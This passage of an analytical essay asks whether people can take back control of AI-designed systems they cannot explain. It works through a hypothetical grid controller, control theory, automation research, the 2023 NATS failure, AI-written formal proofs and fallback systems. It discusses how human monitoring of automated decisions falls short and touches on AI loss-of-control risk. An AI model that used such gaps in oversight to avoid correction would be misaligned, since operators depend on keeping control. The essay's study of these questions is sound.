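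In *After Science*, an article in *Science*, Evans and Duede (2025) argue that AI may increasingly give people control over nature without understanding. Heidari and Mohseni take up this idea and describe a society that asks an oracle questions and always receives correct answers. The society might have a vaccine that works but that nobody can explain, and it could not carry on if it lost the oracle.

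Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a complete account of how they work, and they still prescribe lithium without one. These drugs have made patients much better off. Heidari and Mohseni accept such cases, and would let doctors use an AI-found treatment that had passed clinical trials while research into its mechanism continued. Evans and Duede are concerned that if AI adds new treatments and materials much faster than scientists can explain them, the share of working technology that nobody can explain will grow, even if scientists work as hard as ever.

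How much control people would lose also depends on whether the AI produces something they can use without it. A chemist with the recipe for a new drug can keep making the drug without the AI, and a factory with a chip's design file can keep making the chip. When an AI controls a process from moment to moment, it may not produce any such instructions. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss university EPFL used a neural network to hold hot plasma in place in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting the magnetic coils thousands of times a second. No one could have made those adjustments by hand, even if they understood the network. The physicists could still run the reactor without the network because they had kept their conventional controller.

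## Whether taking back control requires understanding

The physicists at the fusion reactor did not need to understand the neural network to run the reactor without it. So premise 2, that people can take back control of a system only if they understand it, does not hold for every system. Whether it holds for a particular system depends on what people want to do with that system, and on whether they need to understand the system itself or only what it controls.

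### Five acts of control

Taking back control can mean stopping a system, operating it, repairing it, modifying it or replacing it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) quotes a 1975 observation that even highly automated systems, such as power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them.

Suppose an AI designed the controller for a regional power grid. Every two seconds the controller reads thousands of measurements and adjusts power stations, batteries and switches. It has worked well for six years. The grid company has a copy of the program, but nobody can explain its choices, and the company can no longer use the AI that designed it.

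| Act | What people need to know about the grid | What people need to know about the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: disconnect the controller without a blackout | Which settings are safe to leave in place, and for how long | How to disconnect it |
| Operate: keep the power on | Expected demand, and the limits of each line and power station | Nothing, if they run the grid by hand; what each setting does, if they keep the controller |
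| Repair: correct a fault in the controller | What the controller should have done | For a damaged file, how to install a copy; for a design fault, which part causes the bad choices |
| Modify: adapt the controller to a new wind farm | How the wind farm changes the flow of power | Which features of the design depend on the old grid |
| Replace: install a different controller | Everything a controller has to do there | What the old one did, but not how |

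Disconnecting the controller is easy. The difficulty is what happens next, because a grid has to generate as much power as its customers use at every moment. If generation suddenly falls short, the frequency of the current starts to drop from its normal value f<sub>0</sub> at a rate of

f<sub>0</sub> × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × P),

where P is the capacity of the running generators, ΔP is the shortfall, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply P. Take a 50-hertz grid with 10 gigawatts of generators, a shortfall of half a gigawatt and an H of 4 seconds. The frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz a second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 49 hertz, the point at which European grids start to cut off customers, in about three seconds. No operator can react that fast, however well they understand the grid or its controller. People can make the slower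 adjustments, such as starting a power station before the evening peak, but something automatic has to make the fast ones.

People don't have to understand the controller to replace it, but they can still leave out something it did. For example, two distant power stations may tend to swing against each other, and the old controller has damped these swings since its first day. Nobody has ever seen the swings, so nobody lists damping them among the new controller's tasks.

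Of the jobs in the table, only correcting a fault in the controller's design and modifying the controller require people to understand the controller itself. A company that can replace the controller can avoid both. The other jobs mainly require people to understand the grid, and that knowledge is much easier to keep because engineers had it before the AI was introduced. But if AI also planned the grid, it might add lines and batteries that are stable only under this particular controller. Nobody could then fully understand the grid without understanding the controller too.

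### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem seems to show that control always requires something like understanding. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to prove that anyone who controls a system well must have a model of it. Engineers had treated making a model as one option among several. The theorem concerns three things:

- S, the state of the system, which occurs with known probabilities. On the grid this could be how far wind power differs from the forecast.
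- R, the regulator's action, such as a change in the output of a gas power station.
- Z, the outcome, which S and R together determine. Here it is the resulting surplus or shortage of power.

A regulator is a rule for choosing R in each state. The rule may involve chance, so Conant and Ashby describe it by the probabilities p(R|S). They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

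H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a function h from S to R, so it always responds to the same state in the same way.

The proof first shows that all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the entropy could be lowered by shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. The regulator would then not be optimal. Since the actions used in each state all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others without changing the entropy, which leaves the function h.

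For instance, if wind power is one gigawatt short and either a gas station or a battery could supply the difference, a controller that picks between them at random is still optimal. The simplest optimal controller always picks the same one. Conant and Ashby call that controller a model of the system because h maps each state of the system to an action by the controller.

Conant and Ashby admit that the random controller is just as successful without being a model in this sense, and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the 1970 paper does not quite prove its title, since the theorem covers only some good regulators. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy, is also strange for a power grid, because a permanent blackout is perfectly predictable and would therefore count as a success.

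John Wentworth raises two further objections in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The definition of a model is so loose that a regulator that just passed its input through would count as one, however complicated the system. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state S directly, whereas a real controller has only sensor readings.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He gives the regulator data X instead of the state S, and requires it to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, instead of minimising entropy. The best action then depends only on P(S|X), the probabilities of the possible states given the data. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it calculated these probabilities and acted on them, though no part of it has to calculate them.

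To show that a regulator must actually contain a model, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and later receives further data Y that determine which task it faces. M must then contain exactly the information in P(S|X), in one encoding or another, if four conditions hold:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
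3. Storage is costly, so M holds as little as possible.
4. The possible tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different decisions in at least one task.

A summary with less information would lead to worse decisions in some task, and one with more would waste storage. A grid controller faces roughly this problem if it receives weather data in the afternoon but no report of which line has failed until the evening.

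Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem with fewer assumptions. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting states, it and its surroundings stay forever within limits that an observer has defined as good. The observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently as readings come in. But these beliefs may form only a trivial model, and a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. This is how they explain why many simple artificial agents do their jobs with no apparent model inside.

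Even the strongest of these results does not establish premise 2. They concern what a controller must contain, which is at most a model of the grid, and don't imply that any person must understand the controller. If people run the grid by hand, they become the regulator and the theorems apply to them. But an operator who looks up every condition in a table of instructions satisfies the original theorem without being able to explain anything. Under Wentworth's version, people who have to be ready for many different emergencies also need a good idea of what state the grid is probably in, but this is still knowledge of the grid rather than of the controller.

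### Operators who cannot check what they supervise

Bainbridge makes a better case for understanding, based on how people work in control rooms and cockpits. Operators in an automated plant still have to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call for help when it isn't. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.

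Bainbridge calls monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task". The operator cannot check them in real time, because the computer makes them faster, using more measurements and more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the job, that judgement is a poor guide to which decisions to accept.

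An operator at the grid company might see the controller start an expensive gas-fired power station on a mild, windy afternoon. This could be a fault, or a sensible precaution against something the operator has not noticed. The operator is not supervising the controller if they accept every surprising decision, but overriding them all would give up much of its benefit.

Taking over is also hard. An automatic system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so people may have to step in when the plant is hardest to run. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Simulators help with faults that engineers already know about, but "no one can be taught about unknown properties of the system".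 For those, instructors can only teach general problem-solving strategies.

These difficulties matter less when shutting a plant down is simple and cheap, and Bainbridge recommends doing so automatically. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. For failures that develop within seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the plant should not be built. The grid is more like an aircraft, since a region cannot switch off its electricity while engineers investigate.

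According to Bainbridge, if operators have to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Buyers of radio chips make a similar choice when they accept slightly worse performance for a layout that engineers can analyse.

Bainbridge's operators mostly lack knowledge of the plant, which is often lost expertise. She mentions a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The control systems of the time also had human designers, who could usually explain the rules. An AI-designed controller has no such designer to ask, so it is harder to find out why it did something odd, but no harder to disconnect it. Her evidence therefore supports premise 2 for diagnosing faults and for telling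 a bad decision from a good but unexpected one, but not for stopping a system that people can do without.

### Control without an explanation

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, without mentioning understanding. Control requires the ability to set and change goals; a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to counter whatever gets in the way; and parts that do not work against each other. In one of their examples, a delivery driver is in control of the delivery despite not having designed the truck's brakes and being able only to check them, use them, and report them to maintenance if they fail.

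The driver can do without understanding the brakes because someone in maintenance understands them, but the grid company has no one who understands its controller. The requirement for enough capacity is also harder to meet than it looks. It comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs enough different responses for the different disturbances it faces. A company that can only keep its controller or disconnect it has two responses, and neither helps with a design fault that appears when the grid cannot run without the controller.

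Doctors can stop, adjust or replace treatment with general anaesthetics or lithium, even without a full explanation of how the drugs work. An anaesthetist can stop giving the drug, change the dose while watching the patient's breathing and pulse, or switch to another drug. A doctor who prescribes lithium measures its level in the blood, because a harmful dose is not much higher than a useful one. Modifying the drugs themselves is harder. Chemists who want a drug that works like lithium but has fewer side effects have had little theory to go on and have relied heavily on trial and error.

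Steam engines were also in use long before there was a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. But the engineers did know some of the physics involved. In Newcomen's engine, cold water condensed the steam in a cylinder, and atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had known about since the 1640s, then pushed the piston down. In the 1760s James Watt realised that cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the steam, so he condensed it in a separate vessel. He could not have worked out the maximum efficiency of an engine, but he understood Newcomen's engine rather well by the definition used here, because he could explain what was wrong with it and predict what his change would do.

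### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12<sup>4</sup> = 20,736 possible arrangements. Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is initially high and to one side.

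The 140 participants, students in Lille, worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and the speed each had reached. Afterwards everyone took a test in which they had to say which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

In chains that passed on only arrangements and speeds, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap. Test scores did not improve, averaging 4.6 out of ten for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth.

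Half of the chains could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as in the other chains, and their understanding barely changed. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 received a theory about the distribution of weight around the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. People who inherited half of the explanation did better on questions about that half and worse on questions about the other half, apparently because they stopped trying arrangements that would have taught them about the half they were missing. An incomplete explanation from an AI might narrow an engineer's search in the same way.

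The finding about understanding has not held up well. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak writes that his group in Lyon noticed that the test had a third answer, "no difference", which was always wrong. Participants who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost marks by choosing it. When his group built its own copy of the wheel and wrote new tests without this option, it found that understanding rose along with speed.

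*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Speeds again rose along the chains. The researchers also graded people's written theories from 0 to 4, and the grades improved over the first four people in each chain. People with better theories tended to build faster wheels. But scores on the original ten questions were not clearly related to speed or theory quality. The researchers concluded that this test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

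In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin made the more general criticism that imperfect understanding is still understanding. He said the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect, rather than moving the weights at random. Derex and his colleagues accept that reasoning plays some part, though Boyd still thinks the evidence favours the gradual accumulation of improvements.

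Together, the three experiments show that people with partial understanding can improve a device by keeping what works, and that they probably learn something as they do it. The experiments don't show that people can improve a device without any understanding.

### How far the old cases carry over

These cases also bear on the claim that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. This is the first premise of an argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), a page by the research group AI Impacts. Developers make AI models by repeatedly adjusting random systems towards the behaviour they want, so nobody understands the resulting mechanisms, and the argument concludes that powerful systems of this kind are an unprecedented danger. The argument is about AI models, but if its first premise is right,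 unexplained AI-designed systems are also a break with the past. Grace and colleagues note, as a counterargument, that drug development seems to involve a lot of trial and error with little understanding of mechanisms.

If understanding means having a complete theory, the premise is wrong about anaesthetics, lithium and early steam engines. If partial understanding is enough, the premise fits the steam engine and perhaps the wheel, and medicine remains the main exception. Nobody has counted how many technologies fit the premise, so "largely" is hard to assess. The premise would be safer as a claim about making things, because people could nearly always produce their technologies themselves, whether or not they could explain them. Chemists could make ether, and a mechanic could take a steam engine apart and build another. The grid company can copy its controller but cannot produce the next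 version.

The company will need a new version because a grid gains wind farms and loses power stations every year. Ether, by contrast, still works because human bodies are much the same as they were in the 1840s. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the point that copying without understanding can fail when conditions change, using the example of manioc, a root crop that can be poisonous unless people prepare it properly. People have passed on the steps for generations without knowing why each one matters. Those steps can stop working when the materials or the task change, as can a factory's copy of a chip that nobody can explain.

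Trial and error is also riskier on a grid. A student whose wheel was slow lost only one of five attempts, and a doctor who tried a new drug risked one patient at a time. An engineer who experiments on a live grid risks a blackout for everyone connected to it. The engineer could use a simulation instead, but only if somebody understands the real grid well enough to build one.

### Trust in experts and trust in AI

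Some philosophers doubt that AI creates a new problem here, because everyone already depends on things that other people understand. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it can be rational to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence, or even being able to follow it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all of the work or vouched for every part of it. Scientists in such a team have to trust each other's competence and honesty.

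On the widely accepted view, scientists who cannot check each other's work need to trust one another, not merely rely on one another, and they can trust only someone who can be held accountable. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that opaque AI does not fit this view, because when a neural network has picked up patterns that no person can identify, there is nobody to trust about those patterns.

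Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that trust in someone who understands the network is unnecessary if experiments have shown that the network is reliable "for a given context" and the researchers who tested it are trustworthy. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions although nobody can fully explain how it arrives at them.

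Heidari and Mohseni answer that depending on an expert is acceptable because someone in the community still understands. Others can question the expert, dispute the claim, and hold the expert to account. When nobody understands an AI's output, the gap in understanding extends to the whole community.

Ortmann seems right about whether to believe a prediction, but premise 2 is about taking back control. That begins when the AI has failed or is no longer available, and its past reliability is then of little use. AlphaFold2 is also an easy case, because biologists can still determine a protein's shape in the laboratory, though slowly and expensively. The grid controller's six good years show that it was reliable on the grid as it was then. Once a large wind farm connects, the company needs new evidence, though it might get that from tests without anyone understanding the controller.

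The gap that Heidari and Mohseni describe is real, but how much it matters for control depends on whether people need to fill it. They write that, in the extreme, humanity's survival requires keeping the capacity to "reconstruct, revise, or replace" the systems it depends on. Because these are alternatives, a society that can replace all of these systems meets the condition even if it cannot explain any of them. If it cannot replace a system, it will eventually have to revise that system, and will then need people who understand it.

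## Tests, proofs and simpler replacements as substitutes for understanding

The company that runs the power grid cannot explain its controller, but it can test the controller, prove things about it, or keep a simpler system ready to take over. People can do all of this without understanding how the controller works, as long as they know what it is supposed to do.

### The limits of a good record

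Suppose that a system has handled n cases without failing, and that every case had the same unknown chance p of failure, whatever happened in the others. The chance of such a perfect record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the less likely the record becomes, and it would be only 5 percent likely if

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, the chance of failure is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence (Cook, 2010, *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who may otherwise think an operation is safe because nobody has died yet. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 30 times without a death can conclude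 only that the death rate is probably below 10 percent.

The grid controller makes a decision every two seconds, so its six years without a failure amount to about 95 million decisions. That puts its failure rate below roughly one in 32 million decisions. At 16 million decisions a year, it could still fail about once every two years. To show from its operating record that it fails less than once a century, the company would need 300 years without a failure. Running many simulated copies could shorten the wait, if somebody understands the grid well enough to simulate it accurately.

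According to the textbook *Statistics for Business*, the rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the chance of failure stays constant. Two decisions made two seconds apart are nearly the same case, so the controller's 95 million decisions are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. A new wind farm may change the chance of failure, and the old record would then put no limit on it. Hackers also break the second assumption, because they look for inputs that normal use would almost never produce.

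A long record of working correctly may guarantee little, as an air traffic failure in Britain showed in August 2023. Airlines file a plan for every flight, and a program at the control centre in Swanwick works out which part of the route crosses British airspace. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the program had processed more than 15 million plans without this problem. Then it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The original plan included the waypoint DVL, at Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program wrongly matched it to another DVL, at Deauville in France, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid passing bad data to the controllers.

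This failure was consistent with the rule of three. Fifteen million successes put the failure rate below one in 5 million plans, but at 800 plans an hour, a normal rate at busy times, the system processes 5 million plans in less than nine months. The rule also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. This one plan disrupted the travel of more than 700,000 people and cost airlines, passengers and others between £75 million and £100 million.

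Testers can invent rare cases instead of waiting for normal use to produce them, but good tests depend on people who know enough about a system to guess where it might fail. The aviation industry knew that thousands of waypoints share a code with another. However, the failure needed several conditions at once, including duplicate waypoints on either side of Britain and an exit point missing from the original plan. NATS, the company that runs the service, and the program's manufacturer both said nobody could reasonably have foreseen this. The review panel still expected someone to have tested that the program could handle duplicate codes, because NATS had asked for one that could.

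Testers also have to recognise a failure when they see one. A crash is obvious, but a program may run smoothly and give the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If the grid controller wears out the batteries by charging them too often, no alarm goes off, and its six good years may only mean that nobody knew what to look for.

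### Proofs that nobody has to follow

A test covers one input, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Suppose a program copies text into a store with room for 100 characters. Testers can try only some texts, but a mathematician can show that the store holds at most 100 characters at the start and that no step can take it past 100. The program therefore never writes past the end of the store, whatever the text.

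Proofs about real programs are far too long for people to follow, but a proof checker can verify them. A checker, like the one mathematicians used on the AI proofs of 2026, compares each step with a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. People need to trust the checker, which is small enough for experts to examine, but they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) therefore argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

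Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for almost all software. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, the core of a small operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and required 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying a 100,000-line program would take about 230 person-years.

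Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project, done with the company Theorem, that covered 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Google already tested these libraries by *fuzzing*, or feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The researchers turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement about every input, and Claude wrote the proofs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*).

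EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project proved in a few weeks that no input under 64 megabytes can make any of 239 test programs built from the libraries crash, hit a memory error or fail a check written into the test. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude also found bugs and patched them.

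The guarantee has limits:

- It covers the parts of each library that the tests use.
- It assumes one type of processor, RISC-V, with one thread of execution and a fixed amount of memory.
- It relies on a mathematical model of how the Linux operating system behaves.
- It allows a library to give wrong answers, unless the test happened to check for them.

Claude could not prove every statement it tried, and Anthropic published some of those it failed to prove. The comparison with seL4 is also uneven, because the seL4 proof covers what the system does in response to every request, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

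In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the app Signal. One property is that someone who steals a key today cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. The trusted lines state the security properties and describe what each processor instruction does. At 200 lines an hour, a suitable pace for code review, a person could read the trusted lines in 130 hours and the proofs in 20 working years.

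People reviewed every statement of what the code should do, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The proofs do not cover group chats, the phone apps themselves, the generation of keys, or leaks through timing or power use. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team checked the method by putting two old bugs back into the code, and that the system proved each one broke a security property.

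These projects verified programs that people had mostly written, but the method works just as well on programs that nobody has read. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, thinks this is a main reason for the recent excitement about formal verification. People don't fully understand the programs that AI agents write, so engineers want some other assurance that the programs are correct.

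However, a proof applies only to the version of the program it describes. After a change, somebody has to prove the new version correct, and small changes can invalidate long stretches of proof. This takes little effort while people have AI models that can write proofs. They don't have to use the AI that designed the program, and the checker makes it safe to use a model they don't trust. If they lost access to all such models, they could still run the checker on the old proofs, but writing new ones would take roughly as much work as seL4's proof did.

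### The specification gap

A proof checker cannot verify that people asked for the right thing. People have to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do, and they can easily leave something out.

A company might ask for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specify only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof checker would accept a proof of this, even though the company would lose its data by using the program.

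A specification for sorting must also require that each number appear as many times in the output as in the input. If it only requires that every number in one list appear somewhere in the other, a program may still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Even the correct specification permits a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, so at a billion orders a second, the program could take 77 years.

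A programmer spots these problems because they know what people use sorted lists for. Someone who specifies a power-grid controller needs the same kind of knowledge about grids. If they don't know about the swings that the old controller damped, a new one can provably meet their specification and still let the swings grow.

Experts make such mistakes in real specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) examined an encryption library by the company Cryspen, which advertised parts of it as formally verified. One part implements an official American standard for exchanging keys. Symbolic Software found that, since the specification's first version in August 2024, Cryspen's formal specification had computed a different function from the standard. A complete proof would only have shown that the program matched the wrong function. The proof was also incomplete, because the checker was set to assume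 that part was correct and never compared the program with the specification. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that it is important to be precise about what a proof guarantees. The company began revising its documentation.

A verified program can also fail because of a fault in the system it runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified compression program and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof depended on that software being sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but puts little trust in the label "formally verified" on its own, because people use it to mean many different things.

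AI models can help write specifications, as they did for Signal. This brings back some of the original problem, because people then have to understand a machine-written document. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that AI-written formal models can be correct but very hard to prove anything about, much as AI-written code can work but be hard to maintain. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells help with both, but the lengths of the Signal proofs and specifications support their view.

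Still, a specification is usually much shorter than the program and its proofs, and it changes less often. Verification is also good at catching the kind of mistake that caused the air traffic failure. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoints, but the programmers found that part of the code more complex than they expected and left out the necessary logic. If someone had stated the requirement formally, the proof would have failed until the programmers added that logic.

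### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the effects that AI systems have on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) starts from the strict safety standards that already apply to critical infrastructure. AI systems may soon be just as critical to safety, so the paper argues that they should have to meet standards at least as strict, and that above some level of risk their developers should have to supply the evidence. It proposes three components:

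1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may show that harm is sufficiently unlikely and not that it is impossible.

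For the grid, the world model would include the equations for power and frequency, and the specification might require the frequency to stay above 49 hertz. Engineers could then rely on a controller that nobody understands.

The physical world is much harder to describe than a program. A processor has an official manual that lists what each instruction does, and manufacturers build it to match. No such manual exists for weather, the human body, or the behaviour of millions of electricity customers. Someone who wants to prove that a household robot will never hurt anyone has to define "hurt" mathematically and predict what a toddler will do. Even a small chip can behave in ways its model leaves out, so a proof based on the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit would not have applied to the real device.

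One reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the safe side. Take the earlier example of a grid with 10 gigawatts of generators and a shortfall of half a gigawatt. Engineers may not know exactly how many seconds of supply (H) its spinning generators store, but they may be sure that H is at least 3. The frequency then falls by at most

50 × 0.5 ÷ (2 × 3 × 10) ≈ 0.42 hertz a second,

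and takes at least 2.4 seconds to reach 49 hertz. If the engineers can prove that the batteries always make up the shortfall within two seconds, the frequency stays above 49 hertz for every value of H from 3 upwards. Engineers have long designed bridges in this way, with a margin for loads and materials that they cannot know exactly.

The margin protects people only while the assumption holds. Solar panels have no spinning parts, so if they replace enough of the old generators, H could fall to 2. The frequency would then reach 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds, before the batteries have responded. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the grid. The company would have to keep measuring H, and it would know to do so because the proof lists H as an assumption. Testing lacks this advantage, because a good record does not list the conditions it depends on.

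Another reply is that people can change the system to suit the model. Designers of digital circuits already do this by keeping transistors either fully on or fully off. A company could likewise refuse to install a grid controller whose effects it cannot model, though it might have to accept worse performance.

Since 2024, progress has been fastest on the verifier. In the library and Signal projects, AI models produced enormous proofs in weeks, which few people expected so soon. But the projects' world models covered processors and an operating system, which people designed and documented. No comparable project has yet proved the safety of a system that acts on a power grid or on patients. For now, the proposal is much more promising for the digital parts of infrastructure than for infrastructure's effects on people.

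### Falling back on a simpler system

People can also replace a system they don't understand with one they do. NATS had to do this in 2023, when its flight-plan program shut down and staff entered plans by hand at seven terminals in Swanwick. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the program handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour.

The computers held four hours of flight data, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route. Staff spent their time updating flights already in the air, so NATS had to keep others on the ground. At 11:00 it limited British airspace to 360 flights an hour, then cut this to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions just after 18:00. Although the manual system could handle few flights, the Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure.

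NATS estimated that a better manual system, covering 80 percent of the program's work, would need about 200 more staff for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million annually. It also expected that many people typing would make more errors, enough to be an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that the expense was not justified. On cost alone the decision seems fairly close, since the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. The errors are a stronger reason to reject the manual system, because hiring more people would not remove them.

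A simpler system is available in an emergency only if people have kept everything it needs:

- *Designs.* Someone has to keep the drawings and code of the old system, and update them as the equipment around it changes.
- *Tools and factories.* A design file is useless if nobody makes the parts any more, as happened with Thompson's chip.
- *Trained staff.* NATS had terminals at a second centre, in Prestwick, but nobody there had learned to enter a full flight plan.

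Using a skill in daily work is the way to keep it that takes the least extra effort. The Swanwick staff could enter plans by hand because they normally corrected the few that the program rejected. But NATS had staffed the team only for those few corrections, so the team was overwhelmed when it had to enter many more.

The backup also must not fail in the same circumstances as the main system. NATS had a second computer in a separate room with its own power supply, but it ran the same software, so it shut down too when it received the same flight plan. Both computers had shut down within about 20 seconds. Two programs from the same AI model might likewise share a fault, even if their code looks different.

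How much performance people give up varies widely. Google would lose 0.7 percent of its computing resources if it dropped the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered. Going back from the Berkeley agents' processor to the human-made original would reduce speed by 57 percent, and planning flights by hand reduces capacity by more than 90 percent.

Whether a society can bear the loss depends on how long it lasts and what people have in store. If essential needs are E per day, the simpler system supplies F, and people hold a reserve S, they can last

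T = S ÷ (E − F) days.

A town that needs 10 million litres of water a day, but can pump only 6 million under manual control, will empty a 12-million-litre reservoir in three days. If engineers can repair the automatic system within that time, the backup is good enough. If the town can pump at least as much as it needs under manual control, it can manage indefinitely.

People can lose this option even if they keep the old system in perfect order, because demand grows. Suppose that a simple grid controller could carry 85 percent of the power that the AI-designed one can, and that customers now use 70 percent. If their use grows by 3 percent a year, it will pass 85 percent after

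ln(0.85 ÷ 0.70) ÷ ln(1.03) ≈ 6.6 years.

After that, going back to the simpler system means rationing electricity or building more lines first. A government that wants to keep that option would have to compare demand with the simpler system's capacity, much as it already checks whether there are enough power stations for a cold winter.

### Which acts of control the substitutes support

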